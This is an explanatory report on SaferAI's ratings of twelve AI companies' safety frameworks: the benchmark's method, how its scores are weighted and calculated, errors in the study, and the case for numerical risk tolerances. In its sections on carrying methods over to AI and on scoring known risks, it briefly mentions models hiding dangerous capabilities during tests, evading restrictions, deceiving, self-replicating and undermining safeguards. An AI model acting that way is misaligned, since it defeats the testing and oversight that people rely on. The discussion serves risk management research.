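# SaferAI's ratings of how frontier AI companies manage risk

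## What SaferAI rates and the risk management ideas behind it

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates the companies building the most capable AI models on how they manage catastrophic risk. Its researchers read each company's safety framework, the published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its AI models, and compare it with risk management practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies this way on a scale from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy; the company released a new version in February 2026.

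Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. When the first ratings came out in 2024, he said they were meant to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, as Chow reported in TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The ratings website, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, also mentions holding private companies to account. SaferAI has not published a full list of its funders. According to its project page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, it has several institutional and private backers from the AI safety field, so its money comes largely from people who already worry about the risks it rates. Adam Gleave, who gave SaferAI most of his remaining grant budget on the platform, called it a reputable and informed source on AI risk management but thought its leadership was inexperienced for the number of projects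 it had taken on.

SaferAI is involved in the field it rates. It worked on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, and three of its people (Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray) co-wrote both the benchmark and the study that applies it. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI also helped write the safety framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

### How companies came to publish safety frameworks

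METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. The first pilot followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The early documents shared a conditional structure, which METR (2025) breaks down into thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), safeguards on its use, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment.

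Only a few companies had such a policy before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed sixteen initial signatories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the copy in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies must set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They must also explain how they chose those thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them.

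More companies joined later, and twelve signatories had published a framework by the time of the SaferAI study. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung published documents that METR describes as similar, but SaferAI does not rate them.

Since then, the frameworks have gained some legal weight. Companies can show compliance with part of the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. In California, SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation, which is one reason to examine what the frameworks commit companies to do.

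### The benchmark

SaferAI judges the companies' frameworks against an ideal that its researchers wrote. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer would manage risk if it followed the practices of older dangerous industries. The researchers found it striking that the companies' policies hardly refer to the literature on risk management. They also found that the policies lack a well-defined limit on acceptable risk, any quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment of risk, and a systematic search for risks.

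The benchmark takes its method of calculating risk from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in both industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows the possible consequences forward, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could produce it. By assigning probabilities to the branches, engineers can estimate how likely the disaster is and compare the result with a limit. In American aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets that limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert into one per 114,155 years of continuous flying.

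Most of the organisational ideas come from finance and corporate law. American listed companies must have an audit committee on the board and an external auditor for their accounts, and financial firms often add a separate risk committee. The benchmark takes its definition of risk culture from the European Central Bank. The idea of a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment, comes from aviation.

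The benchmark keeps the "if-then" structure that AI companies already use, in which reaching a given capability triggers a given safeguard. It also adopts other AI practices, including tests of model capabilities, red teaming (experts attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. Campos and colleagues want most risk management work done before a model's final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. They argue that developers can plan this far ahead by using scaling laws, which relate computing power to model performance, to predict which thresholds the next model will cross.

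The benchmark has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A 2005 review of standards by Raz and Hillson found five steps common to most industries, beginning with planning and ending with monitoring. SaferAI folds planning and monitoring into the other steps and makes governance a separate component, arguing that AI has little regulation and immature practice. In the ratings, the four components become four equally weighted dimensions, divided into 65 criteria that raters score separately and combine using fixed weights.

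### One risk from identification to oversight

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its next model to attack large companies.

In risk identification, the developer first searches the published literature for known dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and must justify in writing any it leaves out. It then uses open-ended red teaming, which is adversarial testing meant to discover unknown risks. Campos and colleagues give an example from biology. A model that learned nothing dangerous in training may still become dangerous once users can give it very long documents, because it can pick up the missing knowledge from them while answering. A risk assessment based only on what the model learned in training would miss this.

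The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's capability could lead to a particular harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity where possible. For the cyberattack, the steps might be that a criminal group gets access to the model, finds a vulnerability, plants malicious software, and causes the victim losses. Separating the steps lets the developer make an estimate at each one and see where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence.

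Risk analysis and evaluation begins with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over a given period. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as in aviation, and that companies should state their own until a regulator does. They accept a description of a scenario instead of a number for severity, as long as it comes with a probability.

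A tolerance of this kind is no use to an engineer who has a model to test on Tuesday. The developer therefore translates it into two sorts of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of the level of risk, usually a model capability, with a threshold that triggers action. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, with a threshold they must meet once the model crosses a KRI threshold. The benchmark contains a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models, the developer must protect it at security level 3 in order to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The original wording has damages "below $500M", evidently a slip.)

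Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose *n* criminal groups a year try to use the model for a major attack, a fraction *j* of them get past its safeguards, and each group that gets past them has a probability *s* of causing major damage. As long as the result is small, the yearly chance of such damage is roughly *n* × *j* × *s*, which must stay below the tolerance *T*. To use invented numbers, with 20 groups, a 5% chance of success and a tolerance of 1%, the safeguards may let through at most 1% of the groups. If the next model doubles the chance of success to 10%, they may let through only 0.5%. A developer that cannot improve its safeguards that much has to limit the model's capabilities or accept more risk than it said it would. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, since few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

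The hard part is estimating *s*. For this they suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, compare their answers and revise them over several rounds. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would make a better KRI than an ordinary test score, because each would correspond to a stated change in real-world danger.

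Risk treatment is the stage at which the developer puts safeguards in place, and the benchmark distinguishes them by what they protect against:

- Containment measures are security controls that prevent theft or escape of a model, such as isolated storage for the weights and programmes against malicious insiders.
- Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse of a model in use, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, usage monitoring, and identity checks on customers.
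- Assurance processes are methods that give positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm. Proposals include reading a model's internal workings well enough to detect deception. As of early 2025, according to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models.

The fictional Cybench example covers only part of the risk. Security level 3 makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a criminal who opens an ordinary account and asks for help. To cover the whole risk, the developer would also need a deployment KCI, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around the model's safety training.

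The developer compares its tolerance with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the safeguards cannot reach the KCI threshold, development stops until they do. The raters look closely at how firmly a company promises this, and give less credit for discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", that leaves the company free not to act. The developer repeats its measurements during training and after release, because outsiders may build tools around a finished model that make it more capable than it was in the laboratory.

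Risk governance sets out who does all this and who checks it. Our developer would name a senior manager as the owner of the cyber risk, responsible for keeping it within the tolerance. A chief risk officer would advise and challenge that manager but not make the decisions, since people are badly placed to criticise their own decisions. A board committee would oversee senior management. Internal auditors would report to the board, not to the teams they inspect, and outside auditors would supply expertise the company lacks. The company would keep a risk register, an up-to-date document that records the risk's owner, the thresholds, the state of the safeguards and the residual risk. It would also tell the public how it governs risk, and report incidents to regulators or industry bodies.

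### Whether the methods carry over to AI

Aviation and nuclear power reached their present standards partly by investigating disasters. Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why AI developers may not be able to do the same. Some harms, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, could be global or irreversible. Capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has adequate safeguards. Advanced models might undermine the process by hiding dangerous abilities during tests or evading their own restrictions. The expected rewards of AI could also push companies to put speed before safety.

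These reasons are not equally strong. Irreversibility is nearly decisive where it applies, but it applies much better to an engineered pandemic than to the cyberattack above, after which victims could investigate and repair the damage. Commercial pressure is not unique to AI, and it is a better argument for independent oversight than for the claim that people cannot learn from accidents. The possibility that a model conceals what it can do has no obvious counterpart in a reactor or an aircraft. Such concealment could make the KRIs unreliable, and the rest of the chain depends on them.

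If AI has no accident record to learn from, its risks are also hard to calculate, which is a problem for SaferAI. A fault tree can give the probability of an accident that has never happened, but only because engineers know how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. In the cyber case, the corresponding parts are the choices of criminals, the habits of defenders and the abilities of a model that its maker will soon replace. Experts can guess at numbers for these, but they have few past cases to check their guesses against.

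Campos and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how harms would come about and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found unresolved problems at every stage of the risk management process. Some arise before any calculation begins, because safety standards expect a manufacturer to state what its product is for, while a general-purpose model has no single use and what it can do varies with the prompt and the tools connected to it. The paper, which Papadatos co-wrote, supports applying established risk management to AI and aims to bring the two fields closer together.

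A company can appoint a chief risk officer or set up an internal audit without accident statistics, so the lack of them should affect some parts of the benchmark more than others. The scores are consistent with that. Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any rated company achieved on each criterion. The ceiling is 75% for risk governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which contains most of the numerical requirements. They suggest that governance can borrow from established precedents, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing. But the same gap would appear if companies could produce rough numbers and preferred not to publish figures that outsiders might hold them to.

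## How 65 criteria become one score

To rate a company, SaferAI's researchers mark one document, the company's own policy, against 65 criteria and combine the marks into a weighted average. With each mark they publish the passage it is based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so anyone who disputes a score can check it against the policy's text.

### What the raters read

SaferAI scores only a company's safety framework. A company gets no credit for good work that it describes only in research papers or in model cards, the reports it publishes about particular models. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had made public. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the scope. A framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a paper or model card may record something it did once. Large companies publish more than small ones,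 so counting everything would favour them. Model cards also vary so much in depth, even within one company, that the raters could not compare them consistently.

Under this rule, the raters gave Anthropic 0% for open-ended red teaming. Anthropic published research on the practice in 2022, but its framework doesn't commit to it, and the raters couldn't tell whether the company still did it or had tried it once and stopped. Anthropic also published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but the raters scored the older Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

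Rating only the frameworks changes the ranking. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute their result to the wording of the two frameworks. They find that Meta's is more explicit about risk modelling and about monitoring after release, and that Google DeepMind's contains more hedges. They defend the narrow scope by arguing that companies ought to publish these practices, so a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair defence of rating frameworks, but the score still doesn't measure what the company does.

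### From a checklist to a mark

Each criterion has a checklist of what a company's framework should contain. The first criterion is coverage of known risks. For full marks, a framework should cover four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of people; and loss of control, including AI systems that do AI research on their own. It should also divide loss of control into narrower risks, such as deception or self-replication. Raters give further credit to a company that cites the literature behind its choice of risks.

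A company may leave out a listed risk if it justifies its exclusions well enough to score above 50% on the next criterion. No company has done so yet. OpenAI has the highest score, exactly 50%, because it publishes the conditions a risk must meet for inclusion but does not explain why the risks it leaves out fail them.

After working through the checklist, the rater chooses one of seven marks, which replaced the 0-to-5 scale of the 2024 ratings.

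| Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some information, but sparse and underdeveloped |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

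The possible scores are closer together at the two ends of the scale. Stelling and colleagues reason that it takes more precision to distinguish a missing practice from a barely mentioned one than to distinguish two middling efforts. On coverage of known risks, Cohere gets 10%, Amazon 25% and Anthropic 50%. Google DeepMind gets 75% because it is the only company that covers all four areas. OpenAI also gets 75% because it divides the risks of autonomous AI more finely, tracking separately whether a model can work alone for long periods, copy itself, undermine safeguards, or deliberately do badly on tests.

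SaferAI rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, and few of the 780 resulting scores are near the top of the scale. Fifteen are 90% and only one is 100%, which Anthropic received for specifying how often it will test its models, both by elapsed time and by growth in computing power.

The scale's original wording is odd for a review of documents. A mark of 75%, for instance, means "implementation appears thorough", although the raters have seen no implementation. In practice, the marks measure how fully and firmly a text describes something.

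The raters give lower marks for discretionary language. "We may consider" scores less than "we will" because, in their view, a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arrives. Google DeepMind, for example, lists safeguards against misuse that its response "may include", and OpenAI describes "potential safeguards" without committing to them. Each gets 50% for defining its safeguards. The scale has no fixed deduction for a "may", so raters decide how much to deduct in each case. A company that hedges because it doesn't know what will work can therefore score lower than one that promises more than it can deliver.

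Four researchers do the scoring. In the current ratings, one gave the initial marks for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and a second gave those for risk governance. The other two then reviewed all the scores, checking for sound reasoning and consistent treatment of companies, and the team repeated this until few disagreements remained. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, the team re-scored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' marks. The frameworks total more than 100 pages, and the written justifications total more than 100,000 words, about 130 per score. Because the reviewers started from existing marks, the process is better at catching inconsistencies than at showing how often two people scoring separately would agree.

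### The weights

The four dimensions count equally, whatever the number of criteria in each. Inside a dimension the weights differ.

| Dimension | Criteria | Parts and their weights within the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
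| Risk treatment | 21 | Putting safeguards in place 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | 20 | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be. The weights are at least older than the current scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a July score sheet for five companies from a nonprofit that publishes its own AI safety index, has the same weights for risk identification and for the groups of criteria inside it. It differs in structure only in splitting red teaming into smaller items.

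A criterion's share of the overall score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the part and dimension it belongs to. Coverage of known risks counts for 50% of its part, the part for 40% of its dimension, and the dimension for 25% of the total, so the criterion counts for 5% of the overall score. The criterion on exclusions counts for another 5%. Together, these two count for more than all five criteria on setting a risk tolerance, which total 8.75%, even though the benchmark derives its thresholds and safeguards from that tolerance.

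By contrast, a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report counts for little. It makes up 15% of a part worth 10% of monitoring, so a perfect score would add only about 0.19 percentage points to the total. All twelve companies score 0% on it. That seems a low weight for something outsiders need to check the rest of a company's claims. Different weights would change the scores, and the leaders are close enough for this to matter. A rise from 50% to 75% on either of the heaviest criteria adds 1.25 points overall, about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

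Containment and deployment measures are the one exception to the weighted average, because good outside verification can replace internal proof. For each, the raters score how precisely the framework defines the measures (60% of the weight) and what proof it gives that they are sufficient (40%). They score outside verification separately, and that score replaces the weighted average of the other two if it is higher.

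Suppose a framework scores 25% for defining its security measures and 0% for proof, for an average of 15%. If the company also commits to an outside audit that the raters score at 75%, its containment score rises to 75%. The reasoning is that a good auditor can hold a company to account by looking at what it does, even when its public commitments are weak.

The rule has not yet changed any company's score, because no company gets more than 25% for outside verification of either kind of safeguard, and every company that gets any credit for it has a higher average from the other two criteria. The rule also means that a company gains nothing from modest outside verification if its internal work scores higher. For example, OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at the "High" level, the first of its two main capability thresholds. If it dropped those audits, it would keep its 40%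 for containment measures, though it would lose marks elsewhere in the rating.

### Amazon's score from the bottom up

Amazon's scores vary widely, so it is a good example for following the calculation. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards and hardware certifications. The raters gave Amazon 90% for defining its containment measures, the highest score any company received on that criterion.

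Amazon scored 50%, again the highest mark, for proof that these measures are sufficient. It uses formal methods (mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified) to verify some of its security. Under the checklist, a company can score above 50% only if it shows in advance that its measures will meet the required threshold. Amazon scored 0% for outside verification, so the exception does not apply.

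Amazon's other safeguards are much weaker. It lists deployment measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring the model's outputs, but does not specify which apply at each level of capability. It gets 25% for defining these measures and 25% for proof, since it commits to retesting the model with the safeguards in place. It gets 10% for assurance processes.

The rest is arithmetic:

- Containment measures: 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 50 = 74%.
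- All safeguards: 0.35 × 74 (containment) + 0.35 × 25 (deployment) + 0.30 × 10 (assurance) ≈ 38%.
- Risk treatment: 0.50 × 38 (safeguards) + 0.50 × 8 (monitoring) = 23%.
- Overall: (11 + 16 + 23 + 22) ÷ 4 = 18%, where the other three numbers are for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk governance.

Amazon scores 38% for safeguards, the highest of any company, but only 23% for risk treatment, behind five other companies, mainly because it scores 8% for monitoring. Its framework sets no schedule for repeating tests of a model's capabilities and doesn't mention checking that safeguards continue to work.

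Amazon's security score goes through three more rounds of averaging before it reaches the overall score. The 74% for containment contributes 74 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25, or just over three points of the final 18. A perfect score would have contributed a little over four. A company can therefore be the best in the industry at protecting its models from theft and still finish in the middle of the table. This is reasonable in a rating of risk management as a whole, but easy to miss when looking only at the overall score.

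### The twelve companies

These scores are from the main text of the study by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's are for its May 2025 policy, xAI's for its August 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's for version 3.0 of its framework.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
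| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
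| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic leads on risk treatment and risk governance, and OpenAI leads on the other two dimensions. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less overall, and the median score of 18% falls between "barely acknowledged" and "partially addressed" on the scale for individual criteria.

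Companies with similar totals can have very different frameworks. Microsoft's and xAI's totals are two points apart, but Microsoft scores 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them, while xAI scores 22% and 5%. xAI's framework has one of the best risk models in the industry, a five-step account of how someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but on security it offers little more than a statement that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Microsoft publishes no risk models, but it describes its security in detail and ties it to levels of capability.

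Some of the variation in risk identification scores has little to do with a company's size or the strength of its models. Cohere ranks last overall but scores highest (75%) on prioritising the most severe and probable risks, because it describes assessing the likelihood and severity of potential harms and publishes ratings from low to very high. However, these ratings cover harms in general and are not tied to risk models. NVIDIA's formula, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, has the same weakness. Meta, which publishes threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, has the highest overall score for risk modelling (41%). No company scores above 10% on searching for unknown risks.

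### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows the score of an imaginary company that matches the best real company on each criterion, using the usual weights. In decision-making, for example, it has Microsoft's named risk owners (75%), G42's management risk committee (90%), NVIDIA's emergency drills (75%) and release approval rules as clear as Anthropic's or OpenAI's (75%). Its average is 79%, compared with 54% for G42, the best real company on those four criteria.

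The study gives the overall ceiling as 51% in the main results and 54% in the abstract and conclusion. The difference comes from the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation. In the appendix, the highest scores on those criteria combine to 39%, but the table in the main text gives 28%, which is OpenAI's score, the best of any single company. Someone appears to have copied the wrong column. The four ceilings average 51% if this one is 28% and 54% if it is 39%, so 54% is closer to what the definition produces. (A strict recalculation gives about 55%, because the appendix also sets the ceiling for monitoring too low.) The correction brings risk analysis closer to governance, at 39% against 75%, but the order stays the same.

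Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could score nearly three times the median by adopting what their peers already have. This is modest as a claim about documents, because a company could quickly copy the best passages from the eleven other frameworks and add commitments nobody has yet made. All twelve companies, and therefore the imaginary company too, score 0% on three criteria: stating risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity, justifying a tolerance looser than those of other industries, and leaving outside evaluators free to report what they find.

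The ceiling probably overstates what one company could achieve. To reach it, a company would need Amazon's security operation, OpenAI's testing methods and G42's committees, and would have to pay for all of them at the same time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practices that work in one organisation may fail in another. They also say that closing the gap would substantially improve safety only if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which they assume but do not test.

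Choosing the highest of twelve scores also biases the result upward. The raters often have to decide between marks as far apart as 25% and 50%, and some of their close decisions will be generous. The highest score tends to come from one of those. Even if all twelve frameworks were equally good, ordinary disagreement over marks would put the ceiling above the median.

Stelling and colleagues report that 24 of the 65 criteria have their highest score from a company outside the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. For example, a promise to halt development at a dangerous level of capability is easy to make if the company never expects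 to reach that level. If the second interpretation is right, the ceiling set by the top scores partly reflects promises that were easy to make.

The second explanation fits some of these scores better than others. Amazon's encryption and Microsoft's named risk owners require each company to spend money or give up authority now, however capable its models are. G42 also earns the top mark for its detailed security requirements, but these are for its highest capability levels and may not take effect for years.

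The figure of 24 is hard to reproduce. In the appendix, companies outside the five hold the top score alone on 16 criteria, half of them in risk governance, and tie for it with one of the five on another 17. The count of 24 must either include only some of these ties or come from an earlier set of scores.

### Smaller discrepancies in the study

The overall scores in the main text and the appendix agree for all twelve companies, but four governance scores differ by one percentage point. The appendix has Google DeepMind at 12% instead of 11%, Microsoft at 25% instead of 24%, Naver at 18% instead of 17%, and Amazon at 21% instead of 22%. Recalculating from the individual criteria supports the appendix each time. Amazon's overall score is 18% with either number.

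The differences are larger in the study's later discussion of governance, which puts G42 at 42%, OpenAI at 39%, Microsoft at 27% and xAI at 19%, all higher than in the table. Stelling and colleagues do not explain this. Most likely, the text still uses scores from an earlier round.

The appendix's arithmetic contains two further errors. The printed weights for assurance processes are 40%, 40% and 20%, which would give Amazon 12%, but the appendix lists 10%. The scores of all twelve companies fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. The second error is that NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each have 15% for key risk indicators as a group, although none of them scores more than 10% on any of the group's three criteria, and a weighted average cannot be higher than all its parts.

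Neither error changes any company's overall score by more than about half a point. The errors matter more in comparisons on a single group of criteria. For example, Naver's score for key risk indicators should be closer to 5% than 15%.

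## Risk tolerance: the argument that companies do not say how much risk they accept

No company scores above 22% for setting a risk tolerance, and nine of the twelve score below 10%. SaferAI has complained about this since its first ratings. In the forum post that introduced them, it called risk tolerance and analysis the most important part of its framework and reported that companies fell furthest short on tolerance. It also argued that a company should state its tolerance as a number.

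### From a capability threshold to an accepted risk

SaferAI's argument starts with the capability thresholds that companies already publish, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, which pair a level of dangerous capability with a set of protections. Some chance of disaster remains once the protections are in place, and a company that goes ahead has accepted that chance, whether or not anyone there has estimated it. SaferAI concludes that anyone who picks a capability threshold also implicitly picks a quantitative risk tolerance.

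The post illustrates this with a conversation that SaferAI's researchers say they have often encountered. One person thinks ASL-3 safeguards are too weak for an ASL-3 model, because one kind of misuse is quite likely and could kill more than a million people. The other disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. The second person considers 5% acceptable when asked, because the figure would be hard to lower much further and inaction is at least as risky.

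The two disagree about how likely the disaster is, and perhaps also about how likely it may be before a company should stop, but until the last question they seem to be arguing about safeguards. Testing the model can help them agree on the probability, but not on whether 5% is acceptable. SaferAI thinks that many disputes over capability thresholds are about acceptable risk, and that publishing a threshold without the reasoning behind it hides this disagreement.

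A 5% risk is far above what regulators accept in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The 5% figure in SaferAI's conversation has no time period, but it is 50,000 times the highest of these limits and refers to a disaster a thousand times as deadly.

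The inference from a threshold to a risk tolerance is weaker than SaferAI suggests. Releasing a model shows that a company accepted one risk on one occasion, perhaps while misjudging its size, whereas a tolerance is a limit that also applies to the next decision. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may accidentally allow much more danger from one capability than from another. Such a company has no single tolerance to disclose. SaferAI suspects that some developers estimate risk internally and keep the estimates private because numbers seem unserious, but it offers no evidence for this.

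If a company says only that its safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level, a critic who finds the risk too high cannot tell whether the company has a lower estimate of the risk or a looser standard. A stated limit would let the critic tell which. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated limit also shows when standards slip. Anyone can see a limit change from 1% to 3%, but a company can keep the word "acceptable" in a document for years while accepting more risk. Koessler and colleagues add that a company should choose its limit before it finishes a model, because afterward it has strong reasons to decide that the model's risk is acceptable.

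SaferAI also claims that estimating a risk helps a company decide which capabilities to test, because the company has to work out who the attacker is, what steps lead to the harm and where the model helps. It adds that a regulator would find it easier to impose a risk tolerance than to write capability thresholds for a technology that changes so fast. Koessler and colleagues agree that a limit on risk would stay useful over time, because it leaves companies free to find better safeguards. But they warn that a regulator would need a lot of expertise to check the companies' estimates, and might have to produce its own.

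### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's main historical example is probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power. The early estimates were poor, but according to SaferAI, producing them pushed experts to publish their methods and invite criticism. The experts then refined the estimates with regulators, and the industry ended up with a much better understanding of how reactors fail and better safety measures.

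Public authorities set the limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, an operator must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. American regulators consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. They also defined whose risk counted, with one limit for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles.

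This history is a stronger argument for making and publishing risk estimates than for letting each company choose its own limit. An AI company that announced a tolerance but kept its calculations private would not get the outside criticism that, in SaferAI's account, improved the nuclear estimates.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company decides to accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to cause more than $500 million in damage. Its analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year and estimate that each has a 0.5% chance of success if the company adds no safeguards.

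- The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%.
- The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 9.5%, more than nine times the tolerance.
- To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, the company must cut each attempt's chance of success to *p*, where 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.01. This gives *p* ≈ 0.05%.

The safeguards therefore have to stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent. If criminals shared a method that worked, several attacks might succeed in the same year and the damage could far exceed $500 million.)

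A critic can now say that 20 attempts is too few, that 0.5% is too low, or that nobody should accept a 1% chance. If the company finds that its safeguards stop only half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the yearly chance is about 4.9%. The company can then improve the safeguards, hold the model back or raise its tolerance to 5%, which everyone would see. A company that had promised only "acceptable" risk could release the same model without changing its policy.

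A usable number also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which would suit the business cycle, but note that this could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. The company also has to say which dangers the limit covers. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three together, about the same total. Similarly, an AI company that allowed itself a 1% chance of disaster in each of four areas would be accepting almost 4% overall.

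Campos and colleagues deal with this by treating the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants its next model to be good at coding could allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other risks. For a harm that is hard to value in money, their example limit is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

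SaferAI's strictest criterion requires a tolerance stated "as a product of severity and probability". Taken literally, this would treat a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same as a 0.005% chance of losing $100 billion, because both have an expected loss of $5 million. Few people would find them equally acceptable. Koessler and colleagues write that most regulators instead set several pairs of probability and severity. The Dutch nuclear limit, for instance, is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. SaferAI probably means pairs too, since the glossary by Stelling and colleagues gives the example of a chance below 1% of damage above $500 million per year.

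### What the companies say

SaferAI scores how a company sets its risk tolerance on five criteria. Three of them, which together make up 80% of the score, cover how the tolerance is defined. Raters check whether the company describes a tolerance for every risk at least in words, whether it attaches probabilities, and whether it gives both probability and severity as numbers. The other two cover whether the company consulted the public or regulators in setting its tolerance and, if it accepts more risk than industries like aviation do, whether it justifies this, for example with a cost-benefit analysis.

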